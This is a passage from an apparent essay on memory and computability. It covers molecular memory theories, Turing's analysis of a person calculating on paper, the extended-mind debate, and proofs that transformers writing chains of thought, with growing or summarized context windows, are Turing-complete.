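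Folding may also go wrong. An estimated 20% to 50% of the RNA molecules that carry instructions for proteins can take more than one shape, and a different shape would move the parentheses. RNA molecules also last only about seven hours on average, so long-term memories would need another form, perhaps DNA. Akhlaghpour suggests that proteins could hold the folds in place and that programs could compare several copies of a result to correct errors. Nobody has found enzymes that process RNA sequences as combinators.

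### Evidence for and against molecular memory

Several experiments suggest that changes in synaptic strength can't be all there is to memory. Trettenbrein (2015), in *Commentary “Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure”*, discusses work by Chen and colleagues on neurons of the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which a memory could return after its effects on both behaviour and synapses had disappeared. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* describes a similar result in rodents. Researchers could bring back the animals' fear memories after chemically undoing the strengthening of the synapses.

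Cook adds more evidence, much of it from a list by Samuel Gershman. Two neurons must fire within 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other to change a synapse, yet animals can connect events that are hours apart. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis.

None of this shows that molecules inside cells hold the missing information. Pignatelli, Ryan and Tonegawa argue in *What is memory?* that the pattern of connections between cells can store a memory. On that view, a fear memory could survive even if its synapses weakened, because the connections would remain. The short lifetime of proteins doesn't rule out storage at synapses either. Cook describes Francis Crick's proposal that marked molecules could pass their mark on to new ones, so that a synapse would keep its state as all its parts were replaced.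 Biologists know of several proteins that could work this way.

More direct evidence for RNA came in 2018, when David Glanzman's group took RNA from *Aplysia* that had received electric shocks and injected it into untrained ones, which then showed a stronger defensive reflex. If RNA can transfer this sensitivity, it has some role in memory. But strengthening a reflex is much simpler than storing a number or running a program.

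Recent work on gene activity has the same limitation. Cook describes an experiment in which mice learned to expect a reward. Mice in which the gene for one regulatory protein was disabled could not retain the memory over days, and two other proteins were needed to retain it over weeks. These proteins may help preserve a memory stored in synapses, so the result doesn't show where the memory is stored. Cook proposes that the machinery that makes RNA also stores and processes memories, and speculates that a by-product of RNA production changes how neurons fire by binding calcium.

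Any theory that puts memories inside cells also has to explain how they get in and out, which Cook calls the two "missing links". During recall, a signal has to travel from the synapses to the molecules, and the molecules then have to produce the right pattern of spikes, all within about a second. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, whose survey includes Akhlaghpour's theory, likewise finds that the molecular account still lacks a well-supported mechanism. Memory expansion requires even more, because the brain would have to use both links repeatedly during a single computation.

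Akhlaghpour's theory makes predictions that biologists can test. Cells should contain RNA that differs drastically from the DNA it came from, and changing that RNA should alter behaviour or development in predictable ways. Researchers could look for this RNA in data they already have, since standard methods often discard RNA sequences that don't match the genome. The theory would be wrong if researchers could replace most noncoding DNA with random sequences without disrupting cognition, development or the working of cells.

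## Paper and writing as memory for a finite brain

A person whose brain can't add memory can still write things down. Turing modeled his machine on a person calculating on paper, who needs to keep only a fixed amount in their head, however long the calculation gets, because the rest is on the paper.

### Turing's analysis of a person calculating

In the 1936 paper, Turing imagined this person working on squared paper, as in a child's arithmetic book. He replaced the page with a single row of squares, since the second dimension is convenient but not essential, and then set limits on the person:

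- The person uses a finite number of symbols. With infinitely many, some would look so alike that the person would confuse them.
- The person sees at most a fixed number of squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- The person has a finite number of states of mind, since an infinite number would also include some too similar to tell apart.
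- In one step, the person changes at most one symbol or looks at most a fixed distance further along.

A neuron that stores a whole tape in its activity breaks the rule about similar states, which is why noise defeats it.

Turing argued that a finite number of states can be enough for a mind, because a person can write more symbols on the paper instead of using a more complicated state of mind.

The limit on distance means the person can't jump straight to a distant place on the tape. Turing's example is a mathematical paper with numbered theorems. A reader can spot Theorem 12 at a glance, but finding Theorem 157767733443477 requires comparing numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil. Finding a distant place therefore takes many small steps and some extra marks, as it does for any finite control that has no separate label for every cell.

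In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing remarked that a person with paper, pencil and eraser, working under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. Discipline here means following the rules exactly as written, including rules that describe another machine.

### What a long multiplication keeps in the head

Suppose someone multiplies 347 by 86 in the way schools teach.

| Step | Carried in the head | Written on the page |
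|---|---|---|
| 6 × 7 = 42 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 × 4 + 4 = 28 | 2 | 82 |
| 6 × 3 + 2 = 20 | nothing | 2082 |
| The same with 8, one place to the left | 5, then 3 | 27760 |
| Add the two rows | 0 or 1 | 29842 |

The person has to know the multiplication table and the procedure, but these never change. From one step to the next, the person only has to remember the carried digit, which is never more than 8. Without paper, the person would have to remember 2082 while working out 27760.

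The same knowledge is enough to multiply two 1,000-digit numbers. Adding all 1,000 rows at the end could produce three-digit carries, so it is better for the person to add each row to a running total right after finishing it. The person also has to tick off each digit after using it, because nobody can find the 517th digit by eye.

Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand takes a million single-digit multiplications. At two seconds each, this would take 23 days without a break. The 1,000 rows of working would fill about 670 sheets of the size Turing described in 1950. If the person uses an eraser to reuse the space, the two original numbers, the running total, and the current row all fit on four sheets.

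### The External Tape Hypothesis

Turing analyzed calculation, and Wells's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *The External Tape Hypothesis*, applied his analysis to cognition in general. Wells proposed that the brain and the rest of the central nervous system are the finite control, and that selected parts of the environment are the tape. Most computational theories of the mind instead put the whole Turing machine inside the head, where the senses write symbols on an inner tape.

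For example, someone who has been told to turn left at the first traffic lights walks past side streets and roundabouts without changing state, then turns when the lights come into view. The bracket checker behaves the same way in its "match" state, moving left until it finds an opening bracket. Wells analyses an almost identical checker and points out that this state is itself a kind of memory. The machine enters it only after reading a closing bracket, so being in that state records that it has read one, although the control keeps no other record of its past.

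The hypothesis makes attention a central topic in psychology, because attention determines how much of the "tape" a person can scan at once. Memory should be closely connected to movement, since people can't get to a distant place without passing through everything in between. And the brain shouldn't need a detailed inner copy of things it can look at again. These implications are directions for research more than predictions that a single experiment could refute.

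Planning is an obvious difficulty for Wells's hypothesis, because people can think about things that aren't in front of them. Wells replies that a brain has so many states that an event can affect behaviour long afterwards, and that it may also learn to redescribe its own sequences of states in a form it can run through without the original objects. He admits that the second reply weakens the hypothesis, since it allows some symbols inside the head.

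The environment is also less orderly than a tape, because objects move and decay, while a symbol on a tape stays the same until the machine changes it. Wells accepts this but thinks that theories with an inner tape have a similar problem. The philosopher Robert Kirk objects that there is no limit to the kinds of thing that can count as a "3", including a pattern of stones in the desert or a vapour trail. Wells suggests that people recognize such things as combinations of a smaller set of basic symbols.

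Writing avoids most of these problems, because people designed it to have a small alphabet and to stay where they put it. The hypothesis is therefore most convincing for work on paper, the case Turing started from. Wells later applied it more widely. *Gibson's affordances and Turing's theory of computation* (Wells, 2002) treats what an environment offers an observer as a combination of an internal state and a scanned symbol. A later book by Wells gives equal importance to the structure of the brain and of the environment, according to *Conjure a sheep out of thin air*, a review in Times Higher Education.

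### Is the notebook part of the mind?

Philosophers have argued over whether things outside the head can be part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that they can. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape 90 degrees takes about 0.3 seconds with a button, including the time to select the button, and about one second in the imagination. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that people would count the turning as part of the player's thinking if a brain implant did it, so they should also count it when the player uses a button.

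Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

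Clark and Chalmers list four features that make this description fit. Otto consults the notebook whenever it is relevant, can easily get the information in it, and trusts that information automatically. He also consciously accepted the information in the past, although they are less sure that this is necessary.

In their reply, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that being connected to a system doesn't make something part of it. They open with a joke about a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, a nerve makes a muscle contract but isn't part of the muscle.

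In their view, a process is cognitive because of the kind of process it is, and cognition involves states whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The written word "dog" means dog because people use it that way, but nobody decided what the firing of a particular set of neurons should mean. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains process information by different principles from those of notebooks and electronic devices. They accept that cognition could extend outside the head but deny that it does, as Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*.

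Clark and Chalmers can reply that their argument depends on what the notebook does for Otto, not just on its connection to him. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher also deny that the argument commits this fallacy. But they think Fred Adams and Aizawa have raised a good question about when cognition spreads across a connected system, and they answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its symbols mean.

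None of this affects what a person with paper can compute. In the long multiplication, the rules and the symbols on the page determine each step, so the answer is 29842 whether the page is part of the person's mind or only a tool. The distinction only affects whether we say that the mind has expandable memory or that it has a fixed memory and uses an expandable one, as a processor uses a tape drive. *Computational Model of Human Memory* (Hempinstall, 2016) likewise describes external records as another way of providing the same memory functions.

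The conditions for being part of a mind also differ from those for serving as a Turing machine's tape. Otto's notebook could meet all of Clark and Chalmers's conditions and still leave him a finite automaton if it had only 100 pages and couldn't be replaced. Blank paper in a locked storeroom meets almost none of those conditions, but it can extend the tape if someone can fetch a sheet when the last one is full.

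### Are human brains universal computers?

The physicist David Deutsch has called brains "Turing-complete bits of hardware" limited only in speed and memory. niplav (2024) quotes this in an online essay about whether humans are Turing machines, and first gives the strict answer that a brain is only a finite automaton.

According to niplav, many defenders of the claim, when pressed, make a weaker one instead, that a human could carry out any algorithm given enough time, pen and paper. niplav thinks this is true if the universe doesn't limit the amount of computation, but doubts that it tells us much about humans, because a tulip given exactly the right stimuli could also carry out a program by growing in the right directions and knocking over the right objects. The tulip would need much more exact circumstances than a human, but niplav considers this a difference of degree.

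The difference between a person and a tulip looks larger when we compare what each needs from outside. A person needs blank paper and a copy of the program, and someone who has no idea how the calculation will go can provide both. Whoever arranges the tulip's surroundings has to build the rules into them, so the surroundings act as the finite control. Adding blank tape differs from adding new answers to a lookup table in the same way.

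Still, niplav is right that universality isn't much of an achievement. The small universal machine that Chung and Siegelmann used has only 24 rules, so anyone who can follow them can run any program on paper. niplav concludes that humans are certainly not Turing machines but may have some weaker kind of generality that other things lack, though nobody seems to have defined that generality.

Someone can run a program without understanding what it does, so universality doesn't imply that humans can understand any idea, though people sometimes assume it does. For example, a person could check a long proof in an unfamiliar field by applying rules to its symbols, and correctly report that it is valid without knowing what the theorem is about. John Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument uses a similar case, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Some of Searle's critics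 reply that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese, but they don't usually say that the person does.

Understanding may also require holding several parts of an idea in mind at once, which paper can't do for the reader. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and later research showing that experts fit more into each item. Perhaps people can break every idea into small enough pieces, but that would depend on how ideas are built and how people learn. A proof that brains with paper are universal doesn't show that people can do this.

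### How much one person can write

Even for running programs, "enough time" is a large assumption. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) bases its estimate of 10 bits per second on a wide range of human behaviour. For example, a skilled typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second, and each letter adds only about one bit because English is so predictable. An interview in The Transmitter explains that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

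At that rate, 80 years of continuous output comes to about 2.5 × 10^10 bits, or roughly 3 gigabytes. The same output would take up about 25 gigabytes in ordinary text files, because they use eight bits for each letter. Someone who wrote for eight hours a day over 40 years would produce a sixth as much.

A brain can probably store far more than this, but a person can write an exact symbol on paper in a moment, find the same symbol there years later, and take another sheet when the first is full.

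Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the figure of 10 bits seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system (*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). Sauerbrei nevertheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

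The disagreement is partly about what to count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits include only choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which key the typist presses. This is the right measure for a person using paper as a tape, because the next step of the calculation depends only on which symbol ends up on the page, not on the constant adjustments of many muscles needed to write it.

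Estimates for speech are somewhat higher.

| Activity | Bits per second | Total over 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and other deliberate tasks | 10 | 3 gigabytes |
| Conversation in English | 13 | 4 gigabytes |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | 12 gigabytes |

*From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) produced the conversation estimate by using a language model to measure how surprising each word was. This estimate is lower than the one for 17 languages because it takes into account the context of the conversation, which often lets a listener guess what comes next. Using one figure instead of the other changes the total by a factor of about four, which makes little difference to whether one person could finish a very long computation.

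A faster way to write might not help much either. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get around the limit on conscious thought.

Reading takes time too, and a Turing machine has to go back to what it wrote earlier. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* calculates that someone who reads two books a week for 70 years will finish 7,280. The British prime minister William Gladstone claimed to have read 22,000. A library of a million books can still be useful to one reader, but only if it has an index for finding the right page.

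### Passing the work to other people

Turing's paper also gives a second version of the analysis that doesn't use states of mind. The person does one step of the calculation at a time. After each step, the person writes a note explaining how to carry out the next step and write the next note, then goes away and forgets about the calculation. The note and the symbols on the tape together determine the rest of the calculation.

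Turing had one forgetful person in mind, but anyone who can read the note can continue the calculation, so it can run longer than any one person's lifetime. A language model uses the same method when it leaves notes in a file for its next run. Each person still needs only a fixed set of rules, so the group meets Akhlaghpour's condition for memory expansion as long as it can get more paper.

A group can also finish some calculations sooner. If 1,000 people each work out one row of the 1,000-digit multiplication, the single-digit multiplications take 33 minutes instead of 23 days. The group can then add the rows in pairs, which takes ten rounds because each round halves the number of rows. But when every step depends on the result of the one before, extra people can only take over when someone gets tired. Eight billion people each writing 10 bits a second would together write as much in about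 a third of a second as one person would in 80 years, but they would do this kind of calculation no faster than one person working at a time.

Besides people and paper, a relay needs each new person to learn the same rules and interpret the notes in the same way, and it needs someone to recopy the records before they decay. If a later generation misreads a rule, it will carry on with a different computation, perhaps without noticing. Other people's memories are a poor substitute for the records. Clark and Chalmers mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who relied on his wife Nell to remember names, but memories kept by someone else are lost when that person dies, unless they have been written down.

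## How a transformer can use its own output as a tape

A language model that writes intermediate text and then reads it works much like the forgetful person in Turing's second analysis, who leaves a note after every step. The model's weights serve as the fixed rules and the text as the paper. Several researchers have used this idea to prove that transformers with a chain of thought are Turing-complete. Their proofs differ in how much text the model must be able to read at once, how precisely it must calculate and how many tokens it must write.

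### The limits of a single pass

Without intermediate text, a transformer has to compute its answer in one pass through its layers. It has the same number of layers for an input of a million tokens as for an input of ten, so a longer input allows more computation in parallel but no more steps in sequence.

Theorists measure this limit with circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that uniform families of circuits can solve when, as the input gets longer, the longest chain of gates stays the same length and the number of gates grows only polynomially. Each gate computes NOT, AND, OR or majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All gates except NOT can take any number of inputs.

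*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a single pass stays within TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic of one layer, so joining one such circuit for each layer gives a circuit whose depth is also fixed. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages over as many as n positions. The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and a precision that grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. If the precision is fixed, the model falls into AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates, and can't tell, for strings of every length, whether the number of 1s is even.

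TC⁰ circuits can still match brackets nested to any depth and multiply long numbers, neither of which a finite automaton can do. They seem to have trouble with long chains of steps in which each step depends on the one before. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. A single pass certainly isn't Turing-complete, because every problem in TC⁰ can be solved in polynomial time and some solvable problems take longer.

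Writing out intermediate results lets a transformer exceed the limit on sequential steps in a single pass. To find out whether 1101 has an even number of 1s, a model can write the running answer after each digit (odd, even, even, odd). Each new answer depends only on the previous one and the next digit, so every pass is easy. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can compute through 50,000 layers in sequence.

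### Recording a computation step by step

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, gave the construction that many later proofs adapt. (A journal version followed in 2021.) Their transformer produces one output for each step of a Turing machine. The output holds the machine's state and the symbol under its head, which together determine what the machine writes and where it moves. The transformer never writes out the tape. Instead, three layers work out the contents of the one square it needs from the record of earlier steps:

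- The first layer applies the table of rules to every earlier output, which gives the new state, the written symbol and the head's move at each step.
- The second layer uses the moves to work out where the head is now.
- The third layer finds the last step at which the head was on this square and copies the symbol it left there. If the head has never been there, the square still holds its input symbol or a blank.

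The bracket checker from the first section can serve as an example. On the input, it starts in the state "seek" on square 1.

| Step | Square | State | Symbol read | Source of the symbol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | seek | ( | input | leave (, move right, go to seek |
| 2 | 2 | seek | ) | input | write X, move left, go to match |
| 3 | 1 | match | ( | step 1 | write X, move right, go to seek |

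To prepare step 4, the transformer adds up the moves so far (right, left, right), which put the head on square 2, one square to the right of where it started. The head was last there at step 2, and the square held an X afterward. The machine is now in the "seek" state and reads an X, so it moves right again. Garrison's proof, described earlier, relies on the same kind of lookup.

Attention can average the moves but can't add them up, so after three steps it gives an average move of 1/3. To get the position on the tape, the transformer has to combine this average with the number of steps, which comes from its position codes. For the bracket checker, with five states and four symbols, each item in the sequence would be a list of 37 numbers.

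Pérez and colleagues compare their result to Siegelmann and Sontag's because both use networks with a fixed number of neurons, unlimited precision and no external memory. Siegelmann and Sontag's network packs the whole tape into a few numbers, so a tape of 1,000 squares takes thousands of bits. The transformer instead stores the computation in its growing sequence of outputs, and its numbers only have to be precise enough to distinguish the steps. According to the comparison of proofs in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, the precision needed is on the order of log t bits for t steps, or a small multiple of 20 bits for a million steps.

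This transformer is no longer Turing-complete if its numbers have a fixed number of bits. Pérez and colleagues show that without position codes, it gives the same answer to all inputs that contain each symbol in the same proportions, such as ab, ba and aabb. Fixed precision allows only finitely many position codes, so adding them has the same effect as enlarging the alphabet, and the limit still applies.

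### How power grows with the number of steps

In 2024 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal adapted the construction to decoder-only transformers, the kind that most current language models use. These have no separate part for reading the input. To find the last visit to a square, the model has to compare averages over different numbers of steps, which it does with a technique called the layernorm hash. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, use the same idea and spell out the calculation. If the head is on square p after i steps, attention can produce the two numbers p/i and 1/i. Rescaling the pair so that its length is 1 removes i:

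(p/i, 1/i) → (p, 1)/√(p² + 1).

A head on square 2 therefore gives the pair (0.894, 0.447), whether it arrives there after 5 steps or 10. The model compares two pairs by multiplying their first numbers, multiplying their second numbers and adding the two products. The total is exactly 1 if the squares are the same and less than 1 if they differ.

For neighbouring squares far from the start, the total is only slightly less than 1. For squares 1,000 and 1,001, the difference is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. 32-bit arithmetic would round the total to 1 for neighbouring squares from about square 64 onwards. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) note in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that rounding can break constructions of this type on short texts even at 32 bits.

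Merrill and Sabharwal also studied how much a transformer gains from writing more. Kolaitis and Sengupta summarize these results and related ones. In all but the last row of the table, the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| on the order of log n | only problems in TC⁰ |
| on the order of n | everything solvable in linear time, but nothing that takes more than quadratic time |
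| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |
| no limit, with unlimited precision | everything a Turing machine can solve |

A chain of thought whose length grows only as log n, which is about 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens, thus leaves the model in the same complexity class. With polynomially many tokens, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, because it can record a polynomial number of Turing machine steps, and an ordinary computer can calculate that many tokens in polynomial time.

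### One transformer, programmed by its prompt

The proofs so far use a different transformer for each Turing machine, but people use one language model for many tasks by describing each task in a prompt. Qiu and colleagues proved that one fixed transformer can compute anything computable if its prompt contains the right program. It works like Turing's universal machine, which reads another machine's rules from its tape.

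The programs are for a machine with two tapes, A and B, that hold only 0s and 1s. An instruction can move a head, write a bit, halt, or jump to another instruction if the current bit has a certain value. A finite vocabulary can't include a separate token for every possible line number, so a jump gives its distance as a row of plus or minus signs, one for each line. The vocabulary has 23 tokens. One of the researchers' example programs checks brackets.

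As the model runs a program, it writes down each instruction it carries out and whether each jump took place. This record determines what is on both tapes and which instruction comes next. The input is given in the same form, as a list of the steps that would have written it on tape A. A computation of t steps on a two-tape Turing machine takes on the order of t tokens. With more tapes, it takes on the order of t log t.

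The weights don't limit the length of the program, the input or the record. But Qiu and colleagues set these weights by hand to make the model follow instructions exactly, so the result doesn't show that a trained model would run a long program without mistakes.

### The context window as a queue

All these constructions keep the entire record in the context window, so a computation of a million steps needs a window of at least a million tokens, even if it uses only 1,000 squares of tape. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduced the window to the size of the tape, with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision.

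The construction uses the window as a queue, which lets a finite control simulate any Turing machine, as described earlier. Each token holds one tape symbol and a state of the queue machine. The position codes mark the oldest token in the window with a 2, the newest with a 1 and the others with a 0. Attention selects the token with the highest mark, which holds the symbol at the front of the queue. The newest token supplies the current state. The rest of the layer looks up the rule for this state and symbol, and the model writes a token with the new symbol and state. The window then moves forward by one token, dropping the oldest.

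One layer with one attention head, the part of a layer that does a single lookup, is enough. At the start, when the input doesn't yet fill the window, no token has the mark 2, so the model attends to the newest token and adds blanks until the window is full.

A Turing machine can also imitate the transformer. It stores the tokens in the window on its tape, calculates the next one, adds it and erases the oldest. A window of s tokens therefore has the same power as a tape of s squares, up to a constant factor, if the window is at least as long as the input. If the window may grow polynomially with the input, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial amount of tape, a class called PSPACE. One of these is Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, which most theorists expect to take far more than polynomial time to solve.

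This result is consistent with Pérez and colleagues' finding about fixed precision because the two transformers encode position differently. In Pérez and colleagues' transformer, each item keeps the same position code throughout, while Li and Wang's codes depend on an item's distance from the newest token, so they change at every step.

### Fewer tokens per step

With a single queue, a million steps on 1,000 squares take on the order of a billion tokens, because every step requires a pass through the whole window. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, by the same two researchers, reduces the number of tokens with the multi-queue method mentioned in the first section.

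The method splits each tape into two stacks and stores each stack in a series of queues of increasing size. The smallest queue holds the symbols nearest the tape head. When it fills up, half of its contents move to the next queue, and when it runs empty, symbols move back. The model therefore rarely has to cycle through a long queue. Each token holds one symbol for every queue, and each attention head reads the front of one queue, which is always the same distance back in the text.

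A model with more attention heads and layers can manage more queues. Let K be the number of heads per layer times the number of layers. For a two-tape machine with s squares, each step takes on the order of s^(12/K) tokens. With a million squares and K = 120, this factor is about 4, compared with a million for a single queue. Li and Wang estimate that K is between 1,000 and 10,000 for modern language models.

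Neither construction settles who sets the length of the window. Li and Wang call their transformers "constant bit-size" because the learned weights never change, but someone must adjust the position codes for each window length so that they mark the correct distance. An explicit formula gives the codes, so whoever enlarges the window supplies only blank memory and no part of the solution. However, the formula requires the amount of tape in advance. No program can always calculate this for a universal machine, because a program that could would also solve the halting problem. Someone could instead start with a small window and restart with a larger one whenever it was too short. Li and Wang leave open how position codes could adapt during a computation, and whether ordinary training could find such a solution.

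### Counting with softmax attention

The proofs so far use hard attention, which gives all the weight to the token with the highest score or splits it equally among tokens that tie. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight. This makes it hard to copy one symbol exactly, because tiny weights on a million other tokens can add up.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by simulating a counter machine instead of a tape. The model writes one token for each step, and the token shows which counters go up and which go down. A counter's value is the number of times it has gone up minus the number of times it has gone down. Since the machine only tests whether a counter is at zero, attention has to compare how often two kinds of token occur but never has to find a particular token.

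Counting ignores order, which is a problem when the model reads its input. The method works for a row of identical symbols, where only the length matters, but Jiang and colleagues show that it can't recognize palindromes. They add position codes based on the distance between tokens. With these, the model can turn any input into a number and use the counters for the rest of the computation.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a theorem about an ideal learner. Among the transformers that write the correct chain of thought for all inputs up to some length, this learner favours small and simple ones. If that length is great enough for the problem, the transformer it chooses is correct for inputs of every length. Ordinary training works differently, so the theorem doesn't guarantee success in practice. But they also trained real transformers on problems such as recognizing prime numbers, and the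 transformers generalized to longer inputs than those they were trained on.

This proof uses a more realistic kind of attention, but the amount of text it requires is far less realistic. Simulating a Turing machine this way requires counting to enormous numbers, as with Cabessa's synapses, and the model can raise a counter only a little with each token. Brösamle and Eckstein note that the chain of thought can grow exponentially with the number of Turing machine steps, and that the precision then has to grow in proportion to those steps.

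### Low precision and summaries

Brösamle and Eckstein combine softmax attention with low precision and a reasonable number of tokens, but their network grows with the maximum length of computation it can handle. Their transformer writes each position in binary and uses one neuron per bit, so a position below a million takes 20 neurons that each hold −1 or 1. Earlier proofs put the same information into the digits of one or two numbers. Doubling the maximum length adds one bit to each position and a fixed number of layers and neurons to the network.

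This makes softmax attention easier to control. If the highest score exceeds the next one by β, the attention weights for n tokens differ from those of hard attention by at most 2ne^(−β) in total. A β of 16 keeps this error below 1/4 for a million tokens, and a β of 30 does so for a trillion. In the earlier proofs, the gap between the scores of neighbouring squares shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. Here any two positions differ in at least one bit, so moderately large parameters can make the gap wide enough. Additional layers then remove the remaining error by moving any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number. The researchers calculate that a common 16-bit format, bfloat16, is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

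Longer computations need larger networks, so this is a scaling family. But a single program can generate all the networks in the family, and Brösamle and Eckstein wrote one that turns a Turing machine into a transformer. They contrast this with a 2024 proof by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, in which the position codes contain the gates of a circuit for the problem, so extending the codes to a longer text also supplies more of the solution.

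Their second construction uses summaries to shorten the window. After recording a stretch of steps, the model writes out the Turing machine's current tape, state and head positions, then continues with only this summary in its window. Yang and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2025 with hard attention and higher precision. Each summary takes about as many tokens as the tape has squares, so the model must not write them too often. If it waits until it has recorded about as many steps as the last summary had tokens, the total number of tokens stays proportional to the number of steps. A million steps on a tape of 1,000 squares then take roughly two million tokens, in about 1,000 stretches, instead of the billion that a single queue requires. The transformer doesn't clear its own window, so this method also needs a context manager, a procedure around the model that decides which text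 it reads next.

Brösamle and Eckstein tested both ways of writing on Sudoku puzzles. They trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm that fills in a digit, follows the consequences and goes back if it reaches a contradiction. A six-layer model learned to do this well with summaries. Without them, a model of the same size did badly on puzzles that required long texts, even when its training included texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Using eight layers solved the problem, while doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. This is only one task, but the results agree better with their theory, in which longer texts require a larger network, than with proofs in which longer texts require more precise numbers.

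They also trained a larger model with summaries, using only puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens to solve without summaries. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 randomly chosen test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which each took between one and nine million tokens. Hard puzzles need many more steps than easy ones, but the grid is the same size, so they need no more memory and the summaries never get longer than those in training.

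### What each proof assumes

In all of these proofs, the window has to grow with the computation or its tape, so none of them directly covers a deployed model with a fixed window. The table shows how the requirements grow, ignoring constant factors, for a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s tape squares on an input of length n. Only the last three rows use softmax attention.

| Proof | Window | Precision in bits | Tokens written | What else changes for longer computations |
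|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | n + t | log t | t | nothing |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | n + t | log t | t | nothing |
| Qiu and colleagues | t log t | log t | t log t | nothing |
| Li and Wang, one queue | s | constant | t × s | position codes |
| *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, many queues | s | constant | t × s^c, where more heads and layers make c smaller | position codes |
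| Jiang and colleagues | exponential in t | t | exponential in t | nothing |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, full record | t | log log t | t | layers and neurons per layer grow with log t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summaries | s | log log s | t | layers and neurons per layer grow with log s |

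## One fixed model with a fixed context window

The proofs in the previous section require a window that grows, but a company typically trains one language model with a maximum window and a fixed number format, then uses it for inputs of every length. Broad claims about transformers often leave out this difference. For example, MIT's Poggio Lab calls the transformer "a fully capable, programmable computer". What a model with a fixed window can compute depends largely on what happens to the text that doesn't fit.

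### Fixed systems and scaling families

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most proofs of Turing completeness concern a scaling family, in which longer inputs get a longer window or more precise numbers, while a deployed model is part of a fixed system. They define a fixed system as a triple (T, D, C):

- T is a transformer with fixed weights and precision. It turns a window of up to N tokens into probabilities for the next token.
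- D is a decoding rule that picks one token, such as the most probable.
- C is a context manager. It stores text of any length, chooses which tokens T reads at each step, and updates the text with the new token.

Only the text that C stores can grow. The definition would be useless without limits on C, because a manager that could run Python programs would make the system Turing-complete whatever the transformer did. Cui and colleagues therefore consider managers that can make only small changes to the text, such as removing a few tokens from the front or adding a few at the end, and whose other memory is fixed in size.

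Cui and colleagues classify 14 works that claim or suggest Turing completeness for transformers. All 14 let the context window grow, and only two keep the precision fixed. They compare these results to a theorem John Savage proved in 1972. If a Turing machine solves a problem in t steps, then for each input length some circuit with on the order of t² gates also solves it, but no single circuit is universal.

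The comparison is only partly fair. New gates may contain part of the answer, while in several transformer proofs, including the one by Pérez and colleagues, a longer window and more digits of precision add only blank memory. Such a transformer is Turing-complete by Akhlaghpour's criterion. But Cui and colleagues are right that this doesn't describe a deployed model, because nobody enlarges its window while it runs. Their fixed system also needs unlimited storage for the text that C keeps, but that storage can grow without changing the model.

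### Replacing old text with a summary

When a long conversation fills the window, many programs replace the older part with a summary. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex have a command for this. In the version that Cui and colleagues analyse, the manager fills the window from the front of the stored text, prompts the model for a summary, and replaces the summarized text with the summary. The model then continues with the summary and the next part of the input. A summary can be several tokens long, up to a fixed maximum.

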